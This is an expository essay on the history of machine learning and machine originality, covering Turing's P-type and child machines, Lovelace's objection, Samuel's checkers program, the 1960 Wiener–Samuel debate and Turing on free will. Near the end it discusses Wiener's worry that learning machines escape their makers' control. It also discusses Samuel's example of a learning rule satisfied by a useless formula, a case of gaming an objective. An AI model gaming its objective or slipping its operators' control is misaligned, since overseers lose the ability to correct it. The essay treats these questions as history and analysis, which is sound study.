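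The pattern at moment 6 is the same as the pattern at moment 4. Since each pattern determines the next, the machine will now alternate between the last two patterns for ever. It took three moments to reach this cycle. Every five-unit machine must eventually repeat itself, because it has only 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, possible patterns. With 100 units there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> patterns, and the behaviour can be very complicated before it repeats.

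The five-unit machine has no purpose, and nobody can teach it one while its connections are fixed. Turing therefore described a second kind of network with a small circuit in each connection. One setting of the circuit reverses every signal, and another blocks the connection by sending a 1 whatever comes in. A teacher could organise the network for a particular job by changing these settings from outside. Turing claimed that a large enough network with the right settings would do any job, and could even become a universal machine with a limited memory.

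Copeland finds that this is not quite true. If connections can only reverse or block signals, no network of this kind can do certain simple tasks, such as detecting when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Letting connections pass signals unchanged, instead of reversing them, solves the problem. As far as Copeland knows, nobody before Turing had considered building computing machines from trainable networks of randomly arranged parts resembling nerve cells.

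### Teaching by pleasure and pain

These networks took too much labour to work through on paper, so Turing did his teaching on another design, which he called the P-type machine. Like the machines of 1936, it has a table that determines what it does in each situation, but the table has gaps. When the machine comes to a gap, it takes a random digit, 0 or 1, writes it in as a tentative entry and acts on it. If it comes back to the same place, it follows that entry. The teacher can send a pain signal, which cancels every tentative entry, or a pleasure signal, which makes them all permanent.

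The P-type machine acts on a random digit when its instructions leave a step open, and the person outside reacts afterward, whereas the choice machine of 1936 had to wait at each such step for an outside operator to choose.

Turing illustrated this with a machine that has five situations and three visible actions, A, B and C. Each situation has an assigned action, which the machine performs before moving to one of two other situations or, sometimes, staying where it is.

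| Situation | Action | Next if 0 | Next if 1 | What supplies the 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 3 | An entry in the table, at first a gap |
| 2 | B | 4 | 5 | An entry in the table, at first a gap |
| 3 | B | 1 | 2 | An entry in the table, at first a gap |
| 4 | A | 3 | 4 | A separate signal from the teacher |
| 5 | C | 5 | 1 | A one-digit memory inside the machine |

The machine starts in situation 3, where it performs B and finds a gap. It draws a 0, writes it in tentatively and moves to situation 1. There it performs A, draws a 1 and goes back to situation 3. Both gaps now have entries, so the machine keeps moving between the two situations, performing BABABABA. The teacher then sends a pain signal, which cancels both entries. The machine, again in situation 1, draws a 0 this time and moves to situation 2, where a second 0 takes it to situation 4.

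In situation 4, the teacher controls the machine directly and keeps it there while it performs A three times. The teacher then releases it into situation 3, where the gap is still empty. The machine draws a 1 and moves to situation 2.

Turing's example stops here, without a reward. If the teacher then sent a pleasure signal, all three tentative entries would become permanent. The machine would repeat ABB as long as the teacher's separate signal was 0. If that signal was 1 when the machine reached situation 4, it would stay there and perform A until the signal changed. It would have learnt to respond to an order without anyone writing the rule directly into its table.

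The example also shows how crude the method is. The reward confirms the entry for situation 1, although the machine will never be in that situation again and the entry has nothing to do with what pleased the teacher. Pain cancels good entries along with bad ones, and because it affects only tentative entries, a teacher who gives a reward too early can never undo its effect. Turing seems to have later wanted something less rigid. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), he writes that processes a machine has learnt do not produce results with complete certainty, because if they did, the machine could not unlearn them.

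Turing argued that a machine can change some of its rules, even though its rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do, because some rules are permanent and others are only temporary. He compared the permanent ones to the Constitution of the United States. In the P-type machine, the procedure for filling and clearing gaps stays the same throughout, and only the entries in the gaps change.

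### How well the trial went

In the report Turing describes one serious attempt to teach such a machine. The machine had about 1,000 situations and a large external memory, and he ran it as a "paper machine", with a person following written rules. He succeeded in turning it into a universal machine. By the end it could take digits from any two places in its memory, write 1 minus their product in a third, and go to a fourth for its next instruction. Each of the five units performed this same operation, and with enough such steps a machine can carry out any computation that its memory has room for.

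Turing nevertheless called his teaching technique "perhaps a little disappointing", because it was too unlike the way people teach a child. He first ran the machine for a long time with continuous pain. No entry could survive this, so the machine had to keep drawing new digits. After watching its actions for some thousands of moments, he could tell which situation it was in at any time, and so reconstruct its table. He then worked out which digit each gap needed to make a universal machine. After that, he let the machine wander through its situations, giving it pain when it drew the wrong digit and pleasure when it drew the right one. Two years later he wrote that he had taught such a machine a few things, but that the method was "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success.

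This judgement is fair because, although the machine acquired its table through reward and punishment, its teacher already knew the correct entry for every gap. He used pleasure and pain as a slow way to write a program he had designed in advance, and the machine added nothing of its own.

Turing had hoped to go further by teaching a machine to add, then to multiply by repeated addition, and seeing it use its addition routine within the new one. He could picture in some detail how this would happen, but he could not run a large enough experiment by hand. He planned to program both the pupil and the teacher's methods into an electronic computer once one was working, leave it running, and look in occasionally as a kind of "inspector of schools".

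Others did the computer experiments much later. Rouly, in *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*, describes simulated mice that had to find food by smell in an enclosure with four feeding stations, only one of which was active at a time. He adapted Turing's design so that a reduction in hunger counted as pleasure. A control group of 255 mice could smell the food but not learn, and they failed to survive. Most of the 255 mice with P-type controllers also failed. They lasted 2,870 movements on average, but three of them reached about 20,000 and were still alive when Rouly ran out of time and ended their runs. He found that the three had learnt to stay near the food and not explore.

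So a P-type machine can learn something useful without a teacher who has worked out its whole table, although three successes in 255 is a poor rate. Rouly sees only a qualitative likeness to reinforcement learning, a later family of methods in which a program learns from rewards.

### Discipline and initiative

Turing thought his universal machine had only one of the two things intelligence requires. It had discipline, meaning it would carry out any order given in the right language. He wrote that a person with only discipline would have no common sense, would obey the most ridiculous orders without flinching, and would sink into a coma when the orders ran out. He used "initiative" to mean whatever intelligence needs besides discipline, and he thought the next task was to find out what this was in people and copy it in machines.

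For Turing, a typical problem that calls for initiative is to find a number with a certain property. Programs can be numbered, so looking for a program that does a certain job is also a problem of this kind. Trying every number in turn works only for the simplest problems, because the number of a useful program would usually lie, by Turing's estimate, between 2<sup>1,000</sup> and 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. It might be better to give the machine a system of logic and have it search for a proof that would provide the answer. The machine would work through the combinations of steps that the rules allow, making the choices that Turing had left to an operator in 1936.

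Turing suggested two ways to produce a machine with both discipline and initiative. One was to train an unorganised machine in both at once. The other, which he called the direct method, was to start with a fully disciplined computer and add initiative. Programmers would get it to do every kind of job they could, even when using a machine was uneconomical. "Bit by bit", they would be able to let it make more and more "choices" or "decisions". Eventually they could program it so that its behaviour followed logically from a fairly small number of general principles. When these were general enough, nobody would need to interfere any longer, and the machine would have "grown up".

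Turing probably put "choices" and "decisions" in quotation marks because he was borrowing words from human life and did not want to argue about them at that point, not because he was conceding that the machine would not really be choosing. He used quotation marks freely in the report, including around "grown up", "brain" and "taught", and elsewhere in it he wrote without them of the P-type machine making a random choice. In 1950 he also omitted them when he discussed a machine that reasons by the rules of logic. He explained that the rules guarantee that every permitted step is sound, but that choosing well among those steps makes the difference between a brilliant reasoner and a "footling" one.

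Turing makes a more important concession in the next sentence of the report, where he describes the grown-up machine's behaviour as following logically from general principles. The machine would be like a new clerk whose manager lets him approve refunds of up to £5, then £50, and finally tells him just to treat customers fairly and not waste the firm's money. The clerk now decides cases the manager has never thought about, and it would be pedantic to deny that he makes decisions, but he is still applying the manager's principles. The direct method could take a machine this far, and the machine would then have grown up in the sense that its makers could leave it alone. But the clerk might come to think that the firm treats its customers badly and refuse to follow its policy, while nothing in Turing's description allows the machine to revise the principles it has been given.

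### The child machine

By 1950 Turing had estimated how much work teaching might save. He thought a machine would need at most about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of storage to carry on a conversation. He was writing about 1,000 digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his speed would need fifty years to write that much, if they discarded nothing.

Turing proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program would be short. Nobody would get it right the first time, so an experimenter would have to teach one child machine, see how well it learnt, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because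 an experimenter who can see why a machine is weak can often think of a change that will help, instead of waiting for a chance mutation.

Turing did not expect the machine to have a child's ordinary schooling. It would have no legs, so its teacher could not send it out to fill the coal scuttle, and at school the other children would make fun of it. He did not think this mattered much, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate with each other.

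Turing again proposed rewards and punishments. The machine would be less likely to repeat what it had done shortly before a punishment, and more likely to repeat what had led to a reward. He added that these definitions did not assume that the machine had feelings. He also realised that a teacher can convey little this way. Roughly speaking, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so filling 1,000 gaps correctly would take about 1,000 signals. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. The teacher therefore also needed what Turing called "unemotional" channels for giving the machine orders in some language. Rewards and punishments would teach the machine to obey the language, and after that it would need far fewer of them.

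Turing described one version in which the child machine starts out with a complete system of logic. Its memory holds statements such as established facts, conjectures and statements from an authority. Some statements are orders, or "imperatives", and the machine automatically carries out any imperative it classes as well established. For example, when the teacher tells it to do its homework, the machine records as a fact that the teacher has said this. It also has a record that everything the teacher says is true. It combines the two to derive the imperative to do its homework, and then starts the homework.

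A real child can accept both statements, conclude that he ought to do his homework, and go on playing, whereas Turing's machine would act on the conclusion as soon as it reached it. The machine does have some latitude in how it reasons. Some of its imperatives specify which rule of logic to apply next, such as one against using a slower method when a quicker one is known. Turing thought that an authority might supply some of these, but that the machine could produce others itself by generalising from experience. This is probably the clearest example he gave of a decision passing from the programmer to the machine.

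### The random tape and the ignorant teacher

Turing also recommended giving a learning machine a random element. He illustrated the idea with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A systematic search starts at 51 and tries each number in turn, while a random search picks numbers until one works. The systematic search is faster here, because it reaches the only answer, 81, on the thirty-first try, whereas picking at random would take about 150 tries on average. But Turing was thinking of problems with many solutions, where a systematic search may first have to get through an enormous block that contains none. He believed teaching was a problem of this kind, because many forms of behaviour would probably satisfy the teacher.

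In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, which Copeland dates to about 1951, Turing suggested giving each machine a tape of random 0s and 1s to use in making its choices. Experience would then not completely determine how a machine developed, and two machines with different tapes could have the same lessons and turn out differently. The experimenter could also tamper with the tape. He might force particular choices at ten points and find that the machine developed very well. The chance that an untouched tape has the right digits at all ten points is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, so about one in every 1,024 ordinary machines should do as well by luck, and perhaps more, since other combinations may work equally well.

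The calculation supports the modest claim that a few helpful interventions do not give a machine abilities that were out of reach for others of its kind. They save the experimenter from having to educate a thousand machines to find one good one. The claim weakens quickly as the interventions increase, because with twenty forced choices only about one machine in a million would make the same choices by chance. Turing taught his P-type machine by steering it towards the correct digit in every gap. With only a hundred gaps, the chance of filling them all correctly at random would be less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>.

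In the same talk, Turing added a further restriction on the teacher, who was to be a competent schoolmaster with no detailed knowledge of how the machine worked inside. A mechanic who had this knowledge could keep the machine in order. If he suspected a fault, he could return it to an earlier state and ask for the lessons again, but he could not take part in the teaching. Turing reasoned that someone who understood the mechanism could easily arrange the machine's experiences to build it up into a form he had planned beforehand. He considered this cheating, and hardly better than hiding a man inside the machine. He did not expect anyone to follow this procedure while the machines were still experimental, since its purpose was to check that the mechanic was honest.

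By this standard Turing had cheated in 1948, because he began by reconstructing his pupil's table. In 1950 he already expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He used this point to answer Lovelace's objection that machines only carry out orders. The restriction of about 1951 makes the teacher's ignorance a condition of a fair test. If the schoolmaster does not know how the machine produces an answer, he cannot have put that method into it.

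### What the teacher still decides

A dog trainer can teach a dog to sit without knowing anything about the connections between its nerve cells. The dog finds its own way of sitting, but sitting was the trainer's idea. In much the same way, the schoolmaster's ignorance of the machine's inner workings supports the claim that the machine found its own methods, but is irrelevant to who chose the aim.

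Turing wrote in 1950 that we may regard learning as "a search for a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher". A machine that learns this way selects in the full sense of the word, since it has alternatives, picks one and keeps or drops it according to the result. The homeostat did the same, and in both machines something outside the search determines what counts as success. The homeostat could stop searching when it was within fixed limits set by its builder, while the child machine has to please a person, who can reward much subtler things than a magnet staying near the middle.

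Turing thought that a machine's likes and dislikes could spread beyond the original signals. In the talk of about 1951, he imagined that it would come to treat other conditions as desirable because they had often accompanied pleasure. It might also learn to see the schoolmaster's anger as such a bad sign that he no longer needed to punish it. Children acquire many of their aims in a similar way, and we do not usually say that these aims belong to their parents for ever. But the machine's new aims would still depend on what the schoolmaster had rewarded.

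This makes it harder to see how the machine could become the pupil of the 1947 lecture, who adds much to what his master taught him. Suppose the master teaches chess and is fond of an opening that loses. If he rewards the moves he likes, the machine will learn to play the losing opening, and he will punish any improvement it finds. To do better than its master, it needs a reward that does not depend on his opinion, such as a signal whenever it wins. Turing allowed for this when he wrote that the search might aim to satisfy "some other criterion" instead of the teacher. With winning as the criterion, the machine could discover that its master was wrong about the opening, though it would still be playing to win because somebody had decided that it should.

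## Whether a machine that learns does more than carry out orders

Even if the machine discovers that its master's favourite opening loses, a critic could still deny it any credit, because people built it, wrote its learning procedure and told it what counts as winning. Ada Lovelace made the general point in 1843, in a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that the mathematician Charles Babbage planned but never completed. Turing quotes her statement that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

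### The case for Lovelace's view

Hartree, who had complained to *The Times* about the phrase "electronic brain", quoted Lovelace's remark in 1949. According to Proudfoot, he wrote that the phrase would lead a layman to believe that such equipment could "think for itself", which was "just what it cannot do". His reason, which he had given earlier, was that the programmer must settle every possible course in advance. An accountant might, for example, write out how to calculate anybody's income tax, with separate steps for widows, farmers and people with two jobs. A clerk could follow the steps without understanding tax, but if the accountant had forgotten people who take in lodgers, the clerk would not correct the omission. On Hartree's view a computer is in the clerk's position, because the programmer has done all the thinking beforehand and the machine adds only speed. Hartree felt strongly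 about this, and in November 1946 the *Daily Telegraph* quoted him as saying that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism".

In his Lister Oration, *The mind of mechanical man*, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson (1949) would not agree that a machine equals a brain until one could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". The machine would also have to know that it had written the sonnet.

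The word "because" makes the objection much harder to answer. A machine that shuffled words until fourteen lines happened to scan would astonish its builder, but nobody would call it a poet. Credit for a result that follows from orders seems to belong to whoever gave them, and nobody seems to deserve credit for a result of chance. Crediting the machine therefore requires a result that came about in some way other than by orders or chance.

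Turing answered Jefferson by imagining an oral examination on a sonnet written by a machine. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Jefferson had dismissed artificial signs of feeling as "an easy contrivance", and Turing thought Jefferson could hardly say the same of sustained answers like these. The examination is better for finding out whether the machine understands the line than where the line came from, since a student can defend a sonnet that someone else wrote.

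### Turing's replies to Lovelace

Turing agreed with much of what Hartree wrote. Hartree thought people might one day build equipment that did think for itself, perhaps by giving it something like a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning. His complaint was about existing and planned machines. Turing added that one of these might already have the ability without anybody knowing. Even the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any calculating machine that thought for itself. Lovelace had no evidence of this, and Turing remarked that she didn't have to claim everything she could have.

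In his 1951 radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that Lovelace had described very well how people used computers. A mathematician planned the whole calculation beforehand, like a military operation, and the less doubt there was about what would happen, the more pleased he was. Turing agreed that a machine used this way originates nothing, but he thought people could use it in other ways.

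Turing then looked at Lovelace's exact claim, that the engine can do whatever we know how to order. Readers tend to take this to mean that it can do *only* what we know how to order, which Turing thought was false. He accepted that a machine can only do what we do order, because anything else would be a mechanical fault. But a person can give an order without knowing what will come of it, just as he can grow a plant from seed without understanding germination. If a program made a machine do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine "had originated something", rather than that the behaviour was implicit in the program and the originality entirely ours.

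The seed shows that giving an order is different from knowing its consequences, but it is less helpful in deciding who deserves credit. We have little inclination to credit a gardener with the shape of a rose, because he didn't design it, whereas a programmer wrote every instruction. Turing's 1950 reply addresses credit more directly. He wrote that nobody who has done original work can be certain that it did not grow from a seed his teachers planted, or come from following well-known general principles. Denying a machine credit for this reason would mean denying it to most people too.

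Turing also compared an idea given to a machine with a neutron entering an atomic pile. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but in a large enough one it grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds are "sub-critical", meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. If each idea produces 0.8 of another, a single idea leads to a total of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5 ideas. If each produces 1.2, the tenth round alone contains about 6 new ideas, and the number keeps growing. A machine that responds a little and then stops would fit Lovelace's description, and Turing asked whether people could make one that was "super-critical". He admitted that this was not a convincing argument and called it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

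### Whether a surprise only shows that we failed to calculate

Some people held that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him very often, largely because he calculated in a hurry. He might assume that the voltage at one point in a circuit was the same as at another, forget that this was an assumption, and then be surprised by what the machine did. He expected a critic to attribute such surprises to his own creative mental act and give the machine no credit. Turing answered that being surprised requires just as much of a creative act when the surprise comes from a man or a book.

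That is true, but his example still fails. A man who misjudges the weight of his books is surprised when the shelf falls down, but nobody gives the shelf credit for surprising him. If an observer could have avoided a surprise by calculating correctly, the surprise is mainly evidence about the observer.

Turing had a better argument. He thought that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences, and so see no merit in working them out. But when a geometer proves a new theorem from Euclid's axioms, we credit the geometer rather than Euclid, even though the theorem already followed from the axioms. So even if a machine's result was implicit in its instructions, that does not settle who should get the credit.

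The critic can reply that the geometer had to find the proof. When a machine adds 34,957 and 70,764, few of us know the answer in advance, but we would not say that the machine originated 105,721, because somebody has already worked out a method that covers every such sum. The same is true when the answers are impossible to guess. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict new replies from the old ones. Yet the program only applied a rule that Turing had given it. Originality must therefore depend on how a result came about, not just on how few people expected it.

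### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM gave the argument a real example. He had spent his spare time for some years on programs that learned to play checkers, and he demonstrated one on television in February 1956. Samuel estimated in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that following every possible path through a game would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of moves, which would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries at three choices per nanosecond. Neither the program nor its author could calculate the game to the end, so an author who fails to foresee the play has not always been careless.

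Samuel considered starting with a randomly connected network, rather like Turing's unorganised machines, and training it by reward and punishment. He thought the networks people could then build were far too small compared with an animal's nervous system. He instead designed a program that could learn one particular thing.

The program works out its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. It normally looks at least three moves ahead, and further if there are captures to follow up. It scores each position where it stops, then works backwards, assuming that it will choose the highest score on its own turns and the opponent will choose the lowest. Suppose the replies to one move lead to scores of 9 and −4, and the replies to another lead to 3 and 2. The first move is then worth −4 and the second is worth 2, so the program makes the second.

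The score is a sum of terms, each multiplied by a weight. One term compares the number of pieces on each side, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. Others measure features such as mobility and control of the centre. Samuel fixed the term for pieces himself. In the version most relevant here, the program used 16 other terms at a time from a list of 38, replaced the least useful ones as it went along, and set the weights of the terms it used.

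Samuel also tried a simpler kind of learning, in which the program stored positions with their scores. If it looked three moves ahead and reached a position it had already scored by looking three moves further, it got the benefit of looking six moves ahead. This version stored about 53,000 positions and soon learned to imitate expert openings, but it played the middle of the game poorly.

### How experience changes a move

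To revise its weights, the program needed a measure of how good its formula was, and the only one it had was the formula itself. Samuel got round this by having the program look ahead, which makes a crude formula more reliable. The program saved the score of a position and, at its next turn, compared it with the score it got by looking ahead. Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the position was better than the formula had indicated, so the terms that counted in its favour needed more weight, and if delta was negative, they needed less.

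For each term the program keeps a figure between −1 and 1 that records how well the term's sign has agreed with the sign of delta. Early on, each comparison moves the figure one-sixteenth of the way towards 1 if the signs agree, and towards −1 if they don't. The term with the highest figure gets the maximum weight. If its figure is at least *n* times another term's figure, but less than *n* + 1 times, its weight is 2<sup>*n*</sup> times the other term's weight.

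This invented example has two terms, equal numbers of pieces, a maximum weight of 4, and a program that looks only one move ahead. Mobility starts with a figure of 0.5 and control of the centre with 0.2. The ratio is 2.5, so mobility has four times the weight of control of the centre, and the weights are 4 and 1.

| Move | Mobility | Centre | Score with weights 4 and 1 | Score with weights 4 and 2 |
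|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 | 8 − 3 = 5 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 6 = 6 |

The program makes move A, which has a score of 5. At its next turn it looks ahead and gets a score of −1, so delta is −6. Mobility had counted in favour of the position, so its sign is opposite to delta's, and its figure falls from 0.5 to about 0.41. Control of the centre had counted against the position, so its sign matches delta's, and its figure rises from 0.2 to 0.25. The ratio is now about 1.6, which gives mobility only twice the weight of centre control. If the same choice comes up again, the program will make move B.

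Samuel's rule produced this change, but the new weight depended on how the game went. Nobody had put that weight into the program, and it wasn't chosen at random. Jefferson's contrast between felt thoughts and symbols falling by chance leaves out this third possibility, that a result can depend on experience without depending on luck or on what somebody decided beforehand.

Samuel often had the program play itself. One copy, Alpha, revised its weights after each move, while the other, Beta, kept the same formula for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over its formula. If Alpha lost three games, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, in case its revisions had been leading nowhere. Nothing came in from outside during such a series except some first moves that Samuel imposed on Beta, so a determined critic would point out that the final weights were already implicit in what he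 had put into the machine. But Samuel did not know what those weights were, which puts him in Euclid's position, and the program worked them out.

Samuel's program could even correct his mistakes. In his second series of tests, the results after 13 or 14 games indicated that many of the terms had started with the wrong sign, so the formula had been counting advantages as disadvantages or the reverse. Samuel also chose not to improve the program's play by giving it standard openings. It never learned conventional openings and opened weakly, but it soon played a good middle game.

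Samuel's program had clear limits. He wanted it to invent its own terms but could not find a satisfactory way to do this, so it could only choose from his list. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Some fairly good amateurs who played it during the first series called it "tricky but beatable", and Samuel's results show only that it played "a better-than-average" game. In his abstract, he makes the more striking claim that a program can learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better than the person who wrote it.

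### The dispute in *Science*

In a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, Wiener used machines like this one as evidence against Lovelace's view, though he did not name her. In the version *Science* printed the following May, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejects the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. He thought people drew false comfort from this belief because they took it to mean that they could always step in and change what the machine was doing. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this may make them both effective and dangerous.

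Wiener said a checkers machine needed 10 to 20 hours to surpass its programmer, while Samuel said 8 or 10 hours. Neither explains how he counted. Samuel's first test series of 28 games, averaging 68 moves at about 30 seconds each, would have taken around 16 hours, so the two men may have stopped counting at different points. By either count, the program needed less than a day, which matters more to the argument than the difference between them.

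Wiener was impressed that these machines showed originality in how they weighted their strategy as well as in their tactics. He compared levels of policy in a game to the philosopher Bertrand Russell's logical types, which run from classes to classes of classes and so on. A chess player has to settle, in turn, tactics, strategy, the general considerations that should guide strategy, and how much of the past is still relevant. Each level draws on a longer record than the one below. Samuel's program fits this scheme quite well.

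| Wiener's level | What it settles in the checkers program | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | The next move | The program, using its weights |
| Strategy | The weights | The program, using its games |
| General considerations | The list of terms worth measuring | Samuel |
| The relevant past | How quickly old results lose their influence | Samuel |

Wiener classed machines with a rigid policy as the lowest logical type and those that improve their policy by learning as the second. He saw no definite limit to the level machines might reach, though he expected that for a long time the brain would be better at some level. He did not think a player could search for a policy that was best at every level, since the levels never end.

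Samuel's tests show what working at a higher level means in practice. In the first series, bad moves by the program's opponent often misled it into revising its weights wrongly. The program also let new terms become important on too little evidence. Samuel noticed both faults, which the program had no means of detecting. He made its corrections less drastic when delta was positive and had it bring in a new term every 32 moves instead of every 8.

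Wiener's conclusion that learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers sounds stronger than it is. Samuel could not dictate each move of his checkers program in advance and still have it play better than he did. But he could change its rules, return it to an earlier condition or turn it off, so it was still under his control if control means being able to stop a machine and correct it.

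Wiener's argument about time is stronger. He allowed that we may in principle be able to understand any machine we make, but this could take years or even generations, and the machine might have finished its task long before. He compared the operator, who may be able to stop the machine but not know that he should, to a patient who is not paralysed but cannot feel where his legs are. In checkers, nobody is hurt if the programmer needs a week to work out what went wrong, but a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

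### Whose intentions they were

Newspapers covering Wiener's warnings presented him as a new, better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had predicted that machines might take control of mankind. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* contrasts this publicity with Arthur Samuel's reply, published in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it "does not possess a will", and that, apart from the odd malfunction, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from these by following the programmer's rules.

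It is odd that Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, defended the claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. He had not given the program the weights of the terms it used to score a position or, for most of them, specified whether they should count for or against it. He had also announced that such a program could learn to outplay the person who wrote it. He must therefore have meant that whatever comes out follows from what went in, including the rules for learning, even if nobody foresaw it. Wiener never claimed that a machine breaks the rules of its own construction, so he could have accepted this. The two men did not disagree about whether a machine can behave in unforeseen ways.

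They did disagree about whose intentions the machine was carrying out, and Samuel had good evidence for his side. The program's scoring includes a fixed term that favours having more pieces than the opponent. Samuel had explained in 1959 that if someone reverses the sign of that term, the program will play "give-away" checkers. It will look ahead and revise its weights exactly as before, but learning will only make it better at giving its pieces away. He described the sign as one of the instructions that define the machine's task. In my invented example the program came to attach more weight to the centre, and Samuel could call this a subsidiary intention, because it served an aim that he had supplied.

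So the learning machine does more than carry out orders, but only in part. It arrives at preferences that nobody gave it, but it has them only because they serve an aim that somebody else chose. The machine originates means to that aim. Samuel's program did so a good deal more than Ashby's homeostat, because it could go on comparing one way of playing with another, while the homeostat kept the first arrangement that worked.

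It does not follow that a machine could never have a will. In 1960 Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed with him had to believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. A compatibilist can reject both, since she thinks the will can have causes without being an illusion.

Samuel did not change his mind about the danger. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. The draft also shows how close their views had once been, because Samuel still agreed with Wiener's statement from the early 1950s that the danger of machines lay not in any independent will but in their being "a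 material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

### Orders that nobody meant to give

Wiener's warning of 1960 does not depend on machines having a will either. Suppose a programmer writing a checkers program mistakenly types a minus sign in front of the term for pieces. The program will learn to lose its pieces, and it will get better at this the longer it runs. The machine is following its rules correctly. Its aim is not its own in Samuel's sense, because it came from an instruction, but the programmer did not intend that aim, since he wanted the program to win.

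The problem with Samuel's phrase for the programmer's intentions, "as specified in advance", is that what a person specifies can differ from what he intends. The difference is usually too small for us to notice. A human assistant would probably ask the programmer whether he really wanted to lose, but the program can't ask, because the minus sign is the only information it has about his intention.

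Samuel had found a subtler case in his own method. The program adjusts its formula so that its score for the present position agrees with the score it gets by looking ahead. In a footnote, he pointed out that it could do this with terms unrelated to playing well, such as the number of squares on the board, which never changes. A formula that counted only squares would give every position the same score. Delta, the difference between the two scores, would always be zero, and the formula would appear perfect even though it could not distinguish a winning position from a losing one. Samuel prevented this by forcing the program to include the term for pieces.

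Samuel could fairly say that this case supported him. The machine would have been following his instructions, it had no will for him to overcome, and he fixed the problem by changing the instructions. Wiener could answer that Samuel succeeded because he saw the problem before the program ran into it, in a game he knew well and could stop whenever he liked. If the machine were faster and its makers understood the task less well, they might find out what they had actually ordered only when they saw what it had done.

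## Determinism, chance and free will in Turing and Wiener

Samuel denied that his program had a will because everything it did followed from what people had put into it. If determinism is true, everything a person does also follows from what went before, so by the same argument nobody has a will. While Turing was still at school, a famous astronomer told the public that physics no longer threatened free will in this way.

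### Eddington and a will that moves atoms

Lloyd (2013) explains in *A Turing test for free will* that most scientists from Newton's time until the twentieth century believed in determinism because all the laws of physics they knew were deterministic. Quantum mechanics, which physicists developed in the 1920s, gives only probabilities for what an atom will do next. Arthur Eddington, professor of astronomy at Cambridge, applied this to the mind in *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928), a bestseller that went through five printings in two years. Proudfoot quotes his conclusion that science "withdraws its moral opposition to freewill". Eddington thought that nothing in the physical world determines a decision of the brain beforehand, and that the decision affects the future but has no causal connection with the past.

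Turing borrowed the book from the library of Sherborne School in 1929 and again in 1930, for nearly three months in all. He expressed a similar view in a short handwritten note, "Nature of Spirit". *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) says that Turing sent the note in 1932, when he was 19, to the mother of Christopher Morcom, a school friend who had died two years earlier. But Proudfoot points out that nobody knows exactly when Turing wrote it. The archive at King's College, Cambridge, dates it to April 1932, probably relying on Turing's biographer, Andrew Hodges.

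In the note, Turing recalls the old belief that anyone who knew everything about the universe at one moment could predict its whole future. Scientists had since found they could not know the exact state of atoms and electrons, because their instruments are made of atoms and electrons too. Turing inferred that our actions are not predestined in the way eclipses are. He wrote that we have a will that can determine what the atoms do in a small part of the brain, or possibly all over it, and that the rest of the body amplifies the effect. According to the transcript in the Old Shirburnian Society's *Alan Turing and the 'Nature of Spirit'*, he thought that spirit probably governs all other atoms too, from a distance, but that they seem to move by pure chance because they have nothing to amplify its effects.

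The inference does not follow, since something can be settled without anyone being able to know it, like the order of the cards in a shuffled pack. In this note, chance does not make anybody free, because the will determines what the atoms in the brain do, and chance is only how spirit appears where nothing amplifies it.

Eddington also thought the mind must be able to "tamper with the odds" on the behavior of large groups of atoms, though he admitted that this was among the most dubious points in the theory. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger explained the difficulty with the example of a man who may or may not smoke a cigarette before breakfast, in a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Indeterminism and Free Will*. If quantum physics leaves room for the man's choice, one possibility is that he can override the laws of nature.

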